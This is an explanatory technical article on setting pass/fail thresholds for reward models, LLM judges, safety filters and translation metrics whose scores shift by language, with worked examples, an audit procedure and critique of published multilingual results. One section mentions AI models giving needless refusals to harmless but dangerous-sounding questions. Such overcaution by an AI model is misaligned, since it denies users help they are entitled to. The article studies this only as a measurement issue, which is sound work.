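# Setting decision thresholds for learned preference scores when the score scale depends on language

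## Preference scores, cutoffs and calibration

A preference score is a trained model's numerical estimate of how good, or how safe, people would find a piece of text. Companies that build large language models (LLMs) use these scores to train chatbots, block harmful answers, select training data and check translations. Much of this work involves a yes-or-no decision, in which a text passes only if its score reaches a fixed number, called the cutoff or threshold.

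A global threshold applies one cutoff to raw scores in every language, which makes sense only if a given score means the same thing in each language. But Zhou, Resck and colleagues found in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) that the same answer can score higher in Hindi than in English, which makes a global threshold more lenient for Hindi.

### What goes in and what comes out

"Scorer" is a convenient word for any learned system that gives a response a number for quality or safety. The most common kind in chatbot training is the reward model, which takes a prompt and one response and returns a single continuous number. For the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's engineers started from an existing chat model and replaced the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs one value. They trained the result on comparisons. Annotators picked the better of two responses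 to the same prompt, and with public datasets added the collection came to about 2.9 million pairs. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore widens the gap in the right direction. Meta also subtracted a margin from the gap, larger for pairs that annotators had marked as clearly different, so that those pairs ended up further apart. Only gaps enter the formula, which leaves the zero point of the scale open.

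*M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) calls this design a classifier reward model. It distinguishes it from implicit reward models, which are chat models trained directly on preference data, and from generative reward models, usually called LLM judges. In a generative reward model, a general language model judges the answers.

An LLM judge needs a rubric in its prompt and often no special training. Zhou and colleagues gave four judges a 1-to-5 rating rubric written in the language under evaluation. Whole-number ratings are coarse, so many responses tie, and a small change in the cutoff either has no effect or moves many responses across it. Some systems average several ratings to get a finer scale. The judge in *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, can rate seven qualities, including helpfulness and honesty, and its overall score is the mean of those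 ratings.

Safety filters often fall between these two designs. *Shieldstral* (2026) is a language model fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it promotes violence. It assigns raw values $z_{yes}$ and $z_{no}$ to the two answers, and the score is $e^{z_{yes}}/(e^{z_{yes}}+e^{z_{no}})$. Equal values give a score of 0.5, and a $z_{yes}$ one point above $z_{no}$ gives 0.73. For questions like the one about violence, a high score indicates harm, so a response passes if its score is below the cutoff. Subtracting the score from 1 makes higher scores better, as is usual.

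COMET, the best-known family of learned translation metrics, consists of multilingual text encoders that developers fine-tune to predict human ratings of translations. The first versions compared a translation with a human reference, while the later COMETKiwi models need only the source and the translation (Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, *LocQE*, 2026). Because some raters are harsher than others, the developers normalise the ratings before training by expressing each one as a distance from an average. A variant called MS-COMET was trained on raw ratings instead, and Hämmerl and colleagues note the risk that its scores would not be comparable across languages.

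Human ratings give a translation metric an absolute target, which pairwise comparisons do not, but the resulting scales still differ widely. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) lists CometKiwi on a scale from 0 to 100 and MetricX-24 on a scale from 0 to 25, which counts errors, so lower is better. *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026), a dissertation, says COMET scores typically run from −1 to +1. It calls 0.3 decent and 0.5 strong but warns that the interpretation depends on the dataset and the language pair.

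### Ranking and accepting

People use preference scores in two ways. The first is to rank responses to one prompt. Meta's engineers sampled several answers to each prompt and trained the chat model on the one with the highest reward. In *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (2025), CometKiwi scored two translations of the same source, and the pair became training data only if the scores differed by more than 0.05, to guard against noise in the metric.

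The usual test of a scorer is pairwise accuracy, which measures ranking. It is how often the preferred of two responses to the same prompt gets the higher score. Meta's safety reward model averaged 64.5 percent on the company's own safety test set. Its accuracy ranged from 94.3 percent where annotators had called one response significantly better to 55.3 percent where they saw almost no difference.

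Accepting or rejecting a response is a different task, because the response is compared with a cutoff instead of another response. The same score can be used for both tasks. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), for example, uses a filter's probability of harm both to rank test cases and to flag those at 0.5 or above. But a scorer can do well at one task and badly at the other. Meta's team checked whether a reward trained on pairs was also a good measure of a single answer. Three annotators rated answers on a seven-point scale, and the rewards tracked their ratings well overall. This is decent evidence for the prompts they tested, but it does not establish that a given reward means the same in Ukrainian.

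A percentile filter acts as a cutoff whose value depends on the scores in the batch. *AdaRubric* (2026), a method for evaluating LLM agents, offers both an absolute threshold (3.5 in its example) and a filter that keeps the top share of a batch of responses to different prompts. If a batch also mixes languages, responses in the higher-scoring language are more likely to be kept. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, avoids this when cleaning web data. It trains a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and drops the worst-scoring 5 percent of documents within each language. This keeps 95 percent of the documents in each language, even if toxic text is more common in some languages than in others.

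Ranking errors and cutoff errors can also occur together. Hämmerl and colleagues show a German sentence that should end in a blank for the reader to fill. COMETKiwi gave 78.89 to the correct translation and 84.20 to one that filled the blank with an invented word. A cutoff of 80 rejects the correct translation and accepts the faulty one, and any cutoff low enough to accept the correct translation also accepts the faulty one.

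### Cutoffs in use

*Llama 2* describes an early, well-documented cutoff. Meta used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and combined them during reinforcement learning. The safety score became the reward if it fell below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, or if the team had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer. Otherwise, the helpfulness score became the reward. The cutoff was therefore part of the chat model's training, not a filter on its replies to users.

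On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, and 55 percent of all unsafe responses scored below 0.15. A cutoff at that score therefore has a false-accept rate, the share of bad responses it accepts, of 45 percent.

The remaining terms depend on the base rate, the share of responses that were good before any filtering. In 18 percent of Meta's safety comparisons one response was safe and the other unsafe, in 47 percent both were safe, and in 35 percent both were unsafe, so 56 percent of the responses were safe. If the test set had the same mix, about 73 percent of all responses reached the cutoff (the acceptance rate), and about 73 percent of those were good (the precision of the accepted set). The two figures match by coincidence, and both are calculated from Meta's published numbers rather than reported by Meta. The published precision of 0.89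 is for the rejected responses, so it is a poor measure of the quality of the accepted ones.

Current filters use quite different cutoffs. *Shieldstral* uses a cutoff of 0.5, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a technical report from the vendor Astroware AI, describes a filter that scores a response word fragment by word fragment while the chatbot is still writing. It stops the response if the probability of harm reaches 0.975 at one fragment, or 0.70 at two in a row. The higher cutoff catches very short harmful answers, and the lower one catches text that gradually becomes harmful.

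For data selection, *CuratorKIT* gives an example cutoff of 0.7 on the judge's mean rating. In a preference pair, the chosen response must clear the cutoff and the rejected one must fall below it. *PISA-Bench* (2025) uses an unrelated cutoff of 0.7 for translation, treating a CometKiwi score above that value as sufficient quality for exam questions in five target languages.

A round cutoff such as 0.5 or 0.7 is often a convention. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with the error rate that the people responsible can tolerate, such as letting through 5 percent of bad answers. The developer then collects responses with human labels, finds the score at which that error rate occurs, and checks it on separate data. The resulting cutoff is for text like the labelled responses, so if those are all in English, it gives no assurance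 about the error rate in Hindi.

### One cutoff, two languages

In an invented example, scores in language A are normally distributed with a mean of +1 for good responses and −1 for bad ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for each group. Half of the responses are good, and the cutoff is 0. A good response fails only if it scores more than one standard deviation below its group's mean, so 84.1 percent of good responses pass. A bad response passes only if it scores more than one standard deviation above its group's mean, so 15.9 percent of bad responses pass.

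Responses in language B are exactly as good, but the scorer gives every one of them 0.8 more. The cutoff stays at 0.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of good responses | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Average score of bad responses | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Good responses that pass | 84.1% | 96.4% |
| False-accept rate | 15.9% | 42.1% |
| Acceptance rate | 50.0% | 69.2% |
| Precision of the accepted set | 84.1% | 69.6% |
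| Chance that a random good response outscores a random bad one | 92.1% | 92.1% |

More good responses pass in B, which its speakers may welcome, but they also get more than two and a half times as many bad ones.

The last row does not change, and neither does any ranking within a language. Suppose two responses to one prompt score 0.4 and −0.5 in language A, and 1.2 and 0.3 in language B. Both scores are 0.8 higher in B, so their order and the gap of 0.9 stay the same, but only the first response passes in A, while both pass in B. A test of pairwise accuracy would not detect this difference because it checks only the order of the scores.

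The 0.8 is the offset, the amount by which all of a language's scores are shifted. Scores can also differ in spread, or how widely they vary. Suppose that language C doubles every score from A, so that good responses average +2 and bad ones −2, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. At a cutoff of 0, A and C have the same pass rates. At a cutoff of 1, 50 percent of the good responses and 2.3 percent of the bad ones pass in A, compared with 69.1 and 6.7 percent in C. A difference in spread can therefore have no effect on pass rates at one cutoff and a considerable effect at another.

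Sarmah and colleagues point out that some real scores cluster near 0 and near 1, where a bell curve describes them poorly. The percentages would then change, but a constant offset would still not change any ranking.

### From scores to probabilities

A calibrated probability is a score converted so that, for example, about 80 percent of the responses given 0.8 are good. The formula behind *Shieldstral* always returns a number between 0 and 1, but that alone does not make the number a calibrated probability. Checking whether it matches real frequencies requires labelled data.

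In the invented example, the bell curve of the good responses at a score $s$ in language A is $e^{2s}$ times as high as that of the bad ones. If good and bad responses are equally common, the probability that a response with that score is good is $1/(1+e^{-2s})$. In language B, this probability curve is shifted right by 0.8, so the probability is $1/(1+e^{-2(s-0.8)})$. A score of 0 therefore means a 50 percent chance of a good response in A and a 17 percent chance in B. For an 80 percent chance, a response needs a score of 0.69 in A and 1.49 in B.

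In practice developers don't know the bell curves, so they estimate the conversion from labelled responses. A common method, Platt scaling, fits the curve $1/(1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 s)})$, and Sarmah and colleagues use it as one step in setting thresholds. With enough labels, the fit would give $\beta_1=2$ in both languages, with $\beta_0=0$ in A and $\beta_0=-1.6$ in B, so the offset between the languages is entirely in $\beta_0$. A single curve fitted to both languages would lie between these two, too low for A and too high for B.

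The base rate also affects the conversion. Suppose only 10 percent of the responses in language A are good, and the scorer and cutoff are unchanged. The false-accept rate is still 15.9 percent, because it is calculated from bad responses only. But a score of 0 now corresponds to a 10 percent chance that the response is good, down from 50 percent, and the precision of the accepted set drops from 84.1 to 37.1 percent.

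## Testing whether a scorer uses different scales in different languages

Pairwise accuracy cannot reveal an offset between languages, so a developer has to look for one by scoring the same content in several languages and comparing the scores.

Psychologists who translate questionnaires have a similar problem, and they call the property they want measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues against using human psychological tests on AI systems, gives the standard definition:

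$$F(X\mid \xi=y,\,g)=F(X\mid \xi=y)$$

Here $F$ is the distribution of the observed score $X$, $\xi$ is the trait the test is supposed to measure, and $g$ is the group. For a scorer, the trait is the quality of a response and the group is its language, so responses of equal quality should have the same distribution of scores in every language. A weaker condition, metric invariance, only requires scores to rise with the trait at the same rate in each group. A scorer that adds a constant to every Hindi score meets metric invariance but not the full condition.

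Testing whether a measure uses the same scale for two groups of people is hard mainly because it requires finding members of each group who have the same level of the trait. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) explains that such matching is ill-defined when language models take a test in several languages, because the language itself affects how well they do. A scorer is easier to test because its inputs are texts, which can be translated. If the translation is sound, the translated response should be about as good as the original, so any consistent difference in score comes from the scorer.

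### The procedure

1. Collect a few hundred prompts with both good and bad responses, and translate them into every language of interest. A prompt and response, together with all their translations, make up one parallel item.
2. Score each version separately, with the same settings as in real use. For an LLM judge, these include the language of its instructions.
3. For each language, calculate the mean, the standard deviation and the acceptance rate at the cutoff in use. Keep good and bad responses apart, because the acceptance rate of the bad ones is the false-accept rate.
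4. Calculate the differences between languages and put an interval around each by resampling whole items. Draw as many items as the set contains, with replacement, and keep all the translations of every item drawn. Recalculate the differences, repeat a few thousand times, and take the middle 95 percent of the results.
5. Check the largest gap against chance. Shuffle the language labels within each item, recalculate the gap between the highest and lowest language, and repeat. If few shuffles give a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

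Resampling whole items matters because an answer that scores well in English usually scores well in Hindi too. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of $s$ in both languages and a correlation of $\rho$ across $n$ items. The standard error of the difference between the two means is then

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

With 100 items and a correlation of 0.8, this is $0.063s$. A developer who resampled the English and Hindi scores separately would in effect set the correlation to zero and get $0.141s$. The interval would be more than twice as wide as it should be, and the developer could miss a real offset.

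A test should compare acceptance rates at the cutoff the system will use, because the same offset has different effects at different cutoffs. If scores in two languages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an offset of 0.8, a cutoff at the median of the lower-scoring language passes 50 percent of responses in that language and 79 percent in the other. A stricter cutoff that passes 5 percent in the lower-scoring language passes 20 percent in the other. The gap falls from 29 percentage points to 15, but the ratio rises from about 1.6 to 4. For a safety filter, the ratio may well matter more.

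### The same answers in 23 languages

The largest published test of this kind is by Zhou and colleagues, from July 2026. They used RewardBench, an English benchmark in which every prompt has a preferred and a rejected response, and M-RewardBench, its translation into other languages by Gureja and colleagues. The prompts fall into four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard (which includes adversarial prompts), Safety and Reasoning. The team compared the scores of only the rejected responses, which are less likely than the preferred ones to cluster at the top of the scale.

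Eight scorers rated these responses in English and 22 other languages. Four were LLM judges (Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B), and four were reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

Averaged over the four judges and all categories, the same responses scored 3.71 out of 5 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. Hindi's lead of about half a point is considerable on a scale with a four-point range. The reward models scored Greek highest, followed by Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi, and scored English lowest.

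The reward models use different raw scales, so the team standardised their scores before averaging them. English ended up at −0.54 and Greek at +0.54. The unit seems to be the standard deviation among the averages for each language and category, because for one model, URM-LLaMA, the 92 averages (23 languages in four categories) have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. These averages vary much less than individual responses do, so the gap between English and Greek is probably much smaller than one standard deviation of individual responses.

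In the paper's significance tests, language differences were significant for all eight scorers, with p-values below 0.001. The tests treated translations of the same response as unrelated, which makes them conservative for the reason given above. The published test statistics imply that language accounts for roughly 1 percent of the variation in the judges' scores and between 1 and 7 percent in the reward models' scores. Most of the variation comes from differences between the responses. Although language accounts for a small share, the offsets can still move many responses across a cutoff in the middle of the distribution.

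The spread of scores also differs between languages, which comparing only the means would miss. After the team subtracted each language's mean, the reward scores had a standard deviation of 5.92 in English and about 4.7 in Persian, Turkish and Hindi.

Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, was −0.81, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. The association was weaker for the judges.

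This correlation is not direct evidence about low-resource languages such as Yoruba or Quechua, because M-RewardBench classifies all 23 of its languages as high- or medium-resource. It also describes an average over four models. When the team compared individual scorers' language averages, two reward models with the same Llama base had a correlation of 0.59, but some pairs from different families had a correlation near zero.

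Some individual results also reverse the pattern in the averages. M-Prometheus, the only one of the eight trained specifically for multilingual evaluation, gave rejected Safety responses an average of 2.43 in English and 1.67 in Arabic. On Reasoning, both M-Prometheus and the reward model Skywork-Gemma gave English the highest average of all 23 languages. A developer therefore cannot take a correction for Arabic from the published averages and apply it to another scorer, or even to the same scorer on a different kind of prompt.

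### Acceptance rates at a shared cutoff

To see how the offsets affect decisions, Zhou and colleagues set a cutoff for each scorer and category at the median score on held-out data and applied it to all languages. If there were no difference between languages, about half of the responses in each language would pass.

For the reward models, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates was 43.0 points on Chat-Hard, 36.9 on Safety, 33.8 on Chat and 20.1 on Reasoning. The gap may be smaller on Reasoning partly because its mathematics and program code change little in translation.

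The paper's clearest case is the reward model Skywork-LLaMA on the Safety prompts. It accepted 23 percent of the rejected responses in English and 67 percent in Ukrainian, although its pairwise accuracy only fell from 93 percent to 87 percent. This 44-point gap exceeds the paper's headline figure of "up to 43", probably because 43.0 is an average over the four reward models, as its place in a table of category results suggests. If so, individual models can have larger gaps.

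In one example from that model, the rejected response to "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" accepts the question's premise. It scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, and according to the paper, the shared cutoff filters out the English version but not the Ukrainian one. The eight-point difference is good evidence of an offset between the languages, but the claim about the cutoff is doubtful. In the paper's separate test of mixed-language prompts, the same model's median Safety score is −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi. A median over all languages would probably lie well below −4.51, so both versions would pass.

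The paper also describes pairwise accuracy as above 90 percent, but this is true only of some languages and models. The four reward models averaged between 83.0 and 90.9 percent over Chat and Safety, and URM-LLaMA scored only 56 percent on Chat in Hebrew, not much better than guessing. Pairwise accuracy is still a poor test for offsets, since acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points even among the results with more than 95 percent accuracy.

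### How large a gap chance can produce

The gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates among 23 languages overstates the true differences. Each rate contains some random error, which tends to be positive for the highest rate and negative for the lowest, so a gap would appear even if the scorer had no offsets.

Its size depends on the number of items, which is not obvious from the paper. M-RewardBench has 296 Chat, 407 Chat-Hard, 736 Safety and 1,430 Reasoning items in each language, but Zhou and colleagues list 2,300 scores per reward model in each category, or 100 per language. That makes 9,200 scores per model across the four categories. The paper also gives a figure of 36,800 scores "per reward model", but this is four times 9,200 and must be the total for all four models.

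The following estimate is an approximation worked out from these counts, not a result that Zhou and colleagues report. With 100 items and a true acceptance rate of 50 percent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}}=0.05$$

or 5 points. The expected distance between the largest and smallest of 23 independent draws from a bell curve is 3.86 standard deviations. With 23 independent sets of items and no true differences, the gap would therefore be about 19 points.

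The languages share their items, however, which reduces the gap. If the sample happens to contain many high-scoring responses, acceptance rates rise in every language at once, and the distance between them stays the same. In the paper's data, about 81 percent of the variation in reward scores within languages is common to all of them, which implies a correlation of about 0.8 between any two. For bell-shaped scores and a median cutoff, the correlation between the accept-or-reject decisions is lower:

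$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(0.8)\approx 0.59$$

The language-specific part of the error then has a standard deviation of $5\sqrt{1-0.59}$, or 3.2 points. Multiplying this by 3.86 gives an expected gap of about 12 points.

Chance adds little to a large gap and a lot to a small one, because random errors and true differences combine through their variances. Subtracting 12 from every published gap would therefore be wrong. The table applies this reasoning to the published figures, assuming 100 items per language, a score correlation of 0.8 and true acceptance rates that follow a bell curve across languages. The last four rows are for two newer judges that Zhou and colleagues tested only on Safety and Chat-Hard. The assumptions are less reliable for these judges, because their ratings are whole numbers and often tie.

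| Scorer | Category | Published gap (points) | Rough gap without chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reward models, average | Chat-Hard | 43.0 | 41 |
| Four reward models, average | Safety | 36.9 | 35 |
| Four reward models, average | Chat | 33.8 | 31 |
| Four reward models, average | Reasoning | 20.1 | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B | Safety | 32.7 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | Chat-Hard | 29.7 | 27 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Safety | 19.6 | 15 |
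| GPT-4.1-mini | Chat-Hard | 14.0 | 7 |

The reward models' large gaps are clearly not due to chance, but GPT-4.1-mini's 14-point gap is barely larger than chance would produce if the scales were identical. The rank correlation of −0.71 between that judge's average scores and web-text shares is better evidence of an offset. After the paper's offset correction, the reward models' gaps average 11.6 points, which is also about what chance would produce.

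A particular pair of languages is easier to assess. Even ignoring the pairing of items, the 95 percent interval for the difference between English and Ukrainian runs from about 32 to 56 points. The paper presumably singled out this pair from the 253 possible pairs of 23 languages because it was extreme, but a difference of seven standard errors would stand out among far more pairs than that.

More items would help considerably. With all 736 Safety items, the expected chance gap would fall from 12 points to less than 5.

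### Is the translated answer equally good?

All of this assumes that translation doesn't change the quality of a response. Gureja and colleagues report that they translated M-RewardBench with Google Translate, had people evaluate the results, and removed prompts with several errors or with concepts specific to English. They say they did not study the effect of human-written translations. Zhou and colleagues write that professional human translators produced every language version, but Gureja and colleagues' account is more reliable because they built the benchmark.

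They also asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose the better response in a sample of items. After filtering and refinement, the speakers' choices matched the original English preferences in 94 to 98 percent of cases. Part of the improvement came from discussing disagreements with the annotators and updating labels. More importantly, the check was pairwise, so a translation that made both responses somewhat clumsier would pass it, even though an ideal scorer would give both lower scores.

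Translation quality affects scorers. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB 3.3B, a weaker translation model, pairwise accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points.

Still, translation errors probably don't explain the main pattern. Machine translation is generally worse for languages with less data, and worse text should get lower scores, but these languages got higher ones. The responses in question are the rejected ones, though, and translation may have improved some of them by turning awkward English into fluent Hindi or making an insult milder. Bilingual raters could settle this by giving absolute ratings to a sample of responses in both languages. A developer can also translate some responses that people originally wrote in Hindi into English. If the Hindi versions score higher whether they are originals or translations, the direction of translation is not the cause.

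### The language of the judge's instructions

The judges also received Hindi instructions with each Hindi answer, so the half-point shift in their scores could come from the answers, the instructions, or both together.

Changing only the language of the instructions can have an effect of that size. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected more than a million ratings from four judges in 27 languages. Most of the texts they rated were human-written references, such as correct answers and good translations. In one comparison, they translated only the instructions, rubric and score definitions from English into the language of the text. Gemma 3's average rating rose by 0.83, while Aya Expanse's fell by 0.32 and those of two Qwen 2.5 judges fell by 0.20 and 0.10. For Aya, the change was −2.16 in Yoruba and +0.20 in French.

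Poor prompts probably explain some of this. Native speakers had verified the translated instructions for only some of the languages, and Gemma's ratings with the plain English prompt were already unusually low. Also, not all of the changes are in the direction that would explain the results of Zhou and colleagues. Translated instructions lowered Aya's ratings of Persian text by 1.19 on average, yet Aya rated Persian slightly higher than French in the 23-language test, which used translated instructions. The instructions therefore do not seem to be the source of Aya's higher Persian scores, although the two studies used different tasks.

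Small changes to the wording of the judge's prompt can also affect the score gap between languages. With plain English instructions, English texts scored 0.10 higher than texts in low-resource languages, averaged over the four judges. One variant of the prompt named the language and told the judge to apply the same criteria as for English and not to penalise the text for being in another language. With this variant, English texts scored 0.13 lower. The datasets differed partly between languages, so neither figure cleanly measures an offset. The change between them is more informative because the texts were the same.

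An audit of a judge is therefore valid only for the prompt it used, and a developer who edits the prompt has to repeat the audit. To separate the effect of the instructions' language from that of the text's language, the developer can run the audit twice, once with English instructions throughout and once with translated ones. Reward models get only the conversation and no rubric, so their offsets are cleaner evidence that the language of the text itself affects the score.

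### When the rejected response is a refusal

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the Safety results that harmful content in lower-resource languages is more likely to pass a filter. But a rejected response is only the worse of two and may not be harmful. The Safety category includes prompts from XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution using questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. For those questions, the worse response can be a needless refusal. A filter that accepts the refusal lets through an unhelpful answer, which is a different error from accepting instructions for violence.

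The published acceptance rates combine harmful answers and needless refusals, so the false-accept rate for harmful answers in Ukrainian could be higher or lower than the published 67 percent. Separate figures for the two kinds would show which, without any new scoring.

The choice of cutoff also limits how well the results apply to real filters. A median cutoff accepts half of a set made up entirely of rejected responses, and a company is unlikely to run a safety filter that lenient. At a stricter cutoff, the gap between languages would probably be smaller in percentage points but larger as a ratio.

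### Other judges and newer models

The two additional judges in the table above, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, had offsets in the same direction as the original eight. On Safety, both gave the same responses their highest average rating in Hindi and their lowest in English, a gap of 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.28 for Qwen3-32B. Neither is among the newest or strongest models of 2026, although Zhou and colleagues call them frontier judges.

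There is little evidence on newer models. The main experiment in Mehrabi and colleagues (October 2026) used older open models as judges. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) included GPT-5.1 but asked its judges to choose between two answers rather than rate each one. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes an audit tool that damages a good response in one of five ways and checks whether the judge prefers the original. The tool needs no human labels, so it suits languages with few annotators, but it also tests only choices. One could adapt it by having the judge rate the original and damaged versions separately in every language. It is not known whether the latest models have offsets of the same size, so a developer who uses one will have to audit that model for them.

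Asking a judge to choose between answers in two languages is no substitute for comparing the scores it gives in each language. In experiments by Zhou, Luo and colleagues, the judge saw one answer in English and one in another language. Most models favoured the English answer when the question was in English, and Aya Expanse almost always preferred English even when the question was in the other language. Yet when Aya rated chat responses one at a time in the 23-language test, it gave Hindi 4.64 and English 4.42. The first study used multiple-choice answers rather than chat responses, but the results show that the same model can favour English in a direct comparison and give higher absolute scores to Hindi.

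Many studies report agreement between languages instead of average scores. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave five judges correct answers in 25 languages, with English instructions. They used Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, to measure how well the verdicts on translations of the same answer agreed. The average was about 0.3. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports values between 0.20 and 0.55 for its base judge on six datasets.

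Kappa is a poor way to detect an offset. It does not show which language gets the higher scores, and it can be low even if the verdicts rarely differ. In Fu and Liu's question-answering test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7 percent of the correct answers, with a kappa of 0.14. Those two numbers imply that its verdicts on two translations of the same answer agreed about 96 percent of the time. Kappa was low because almost every verdict was "correct", so chance alone would produce about 95 percent agreement.

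Studies also disagree about the direction of the offset. According to Zhou, Luo and colleagues, several earlier studies, including Fu and Liu's, found that judges give lower scores to text in low-resource languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of multilingual studies, warns instead that judges often overestimate quality in these languages. The survey found only 33 relevant papers among 650 that mention LLM judges, and many of them relied on a single judge.

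Both findings could be correct if the direction of the error depends on the quality of the response. Fu and Liu used correct answers, which should get the top rating, so a judge that is less certain in Telugu can only err downwards. The 23-language test used rejected responses, which leave plenty of room to err upwards. A scorer that pulls scores towards the middle in less familiar languages would underrate good responses and overrate bad ones. This difference in spread is still a conjecture, though it fits the narrower spread of reward scores in Hindi and Persian. Zhou and colleagues needed scores for the preferred responses to calculate pairwise accuracy, so the data for a first check already exist. If the preferred responses also score higher in Hindi than in English, the whole scale is shifted. If they score lower, subtracting a constant from every Hindi score would make good responses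 even harder to accept.

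## Why scores shift with language

Reward models are usually trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which cannot rule out an offset between scores in different languages. This explains why offsets can exist, but not why languages with less text on the web tend to get higher scores. The main proposed explanation is the model's uncertainty, but the evidence for it is weak.

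### What pairwise training leaves open

Reward models usually learn scores from pairwise comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, Bradley–Terry gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and predicts that $i$ beats $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ turns this into $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

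Now add any function $c(x)$ of the prompt to the score, so that $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$. For the preferred response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$,

$$r'(x,y_c)-r'(x,y_r)=r(x,y_c)+c(x)-r(x,y_r)-c(x)=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, and pairwise accuracy depends only on the sign of that difference, so both are the same for $r$ and $r'$. Best-of-n selection, which samples $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, also picks the same response, because all $n$ scores shift by the same $c(x)$. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran into this problem when they combined several reward models, because the median of the models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own $c(x)$.

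The prompt usually determines the response language, since a Hindi prompt normally gets a Hindi response. So $c(x)$ can be a language offset, such as 0.8 for every Hindi prompt and 0 for every English one. Collecting more of the usual preference data would not remove this offset, even if half the data were in Hindi.

The loss limits the spread of the scores. Doubling a score gap from 2 to 4 raises the predicted share of people who prefer the better response from 88 to 98 percent, and the loss goes up if the true share is 88 percent. But the fitted gap also depends on how much annotators disagree. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) show in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the formula follows if annotators' errors have the same distribution for every prompt and response. If only 73 percent of Hindi annotators preferred the better response, the fitted gap would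 be 1 instead of 2. The spread can therefore differ between languages even if training works as intended.

### What limits the offset

If $c(x)$ could vary freely from prompt to prompt, scores for different prompts would not be comparable at all. In practice, a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt. It computes each score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that standard training depends entirely on this generalisation across prompts to learn how strong a preference is.

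The generalisation can work quite well within one language. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to score four responses to each of 378 English prompts, and kept the top 30 percent of all the responses. On a human rating scale from 0 to 4, the selected responses averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, cannot change any ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The prompt-level part of the scores therefore contained information about quality, even though three of the six models had learned only from pairs. One of those three, Skywork-LLaMA, accepted far more of the rejected responses in Ukrainian than in English, so scores that are fairly comparable across English prompts can still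 have a large offset between languages.

Shared weights can also create an offset. In the usual design, the last step multiplies the embedding $h$ by a list of weights $w$, so that $r=w\cdot h$. If translating a conversation from English to Hindi changes its embedding by $\delta$ on average, the average score changes by $w\cdot\delta$. In a pair of Hindi responses, both embeddings contain this change, so it cancels, and training on the pair does not directly push $w\cdot\delta$ toward zero. The value of $w\cdot\delta$ depends on the starting weights and on whatever else the network has learned. If the embeddings of Hindi text resemble those of English text with a feature that annotators like, Hindi text will get the same increase in score.

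This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from features other than language. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found directions in the embeddings of reward models that correspond to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer. Removing a direction reduced the corresponding bias. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models from base models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. These reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but two with different base models disagreed more than half the time about the best of 16 responses. This dependence on the base model could also explain why language offsets vary so much between model families.

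Comparing a Hindi response with an English one would constrain the offset directly, and Sun and colleagues see no theoretical need to restrict comparisons to a single prompt. With an offset of 0.8, a reward model predicts that people will choose a Hindi response over an equally good English one 69 percent of the time. If bilingual annotators split evenly, training pushes the offset towards zero. But if they simply like one language better, that preference becomes part of the scores.

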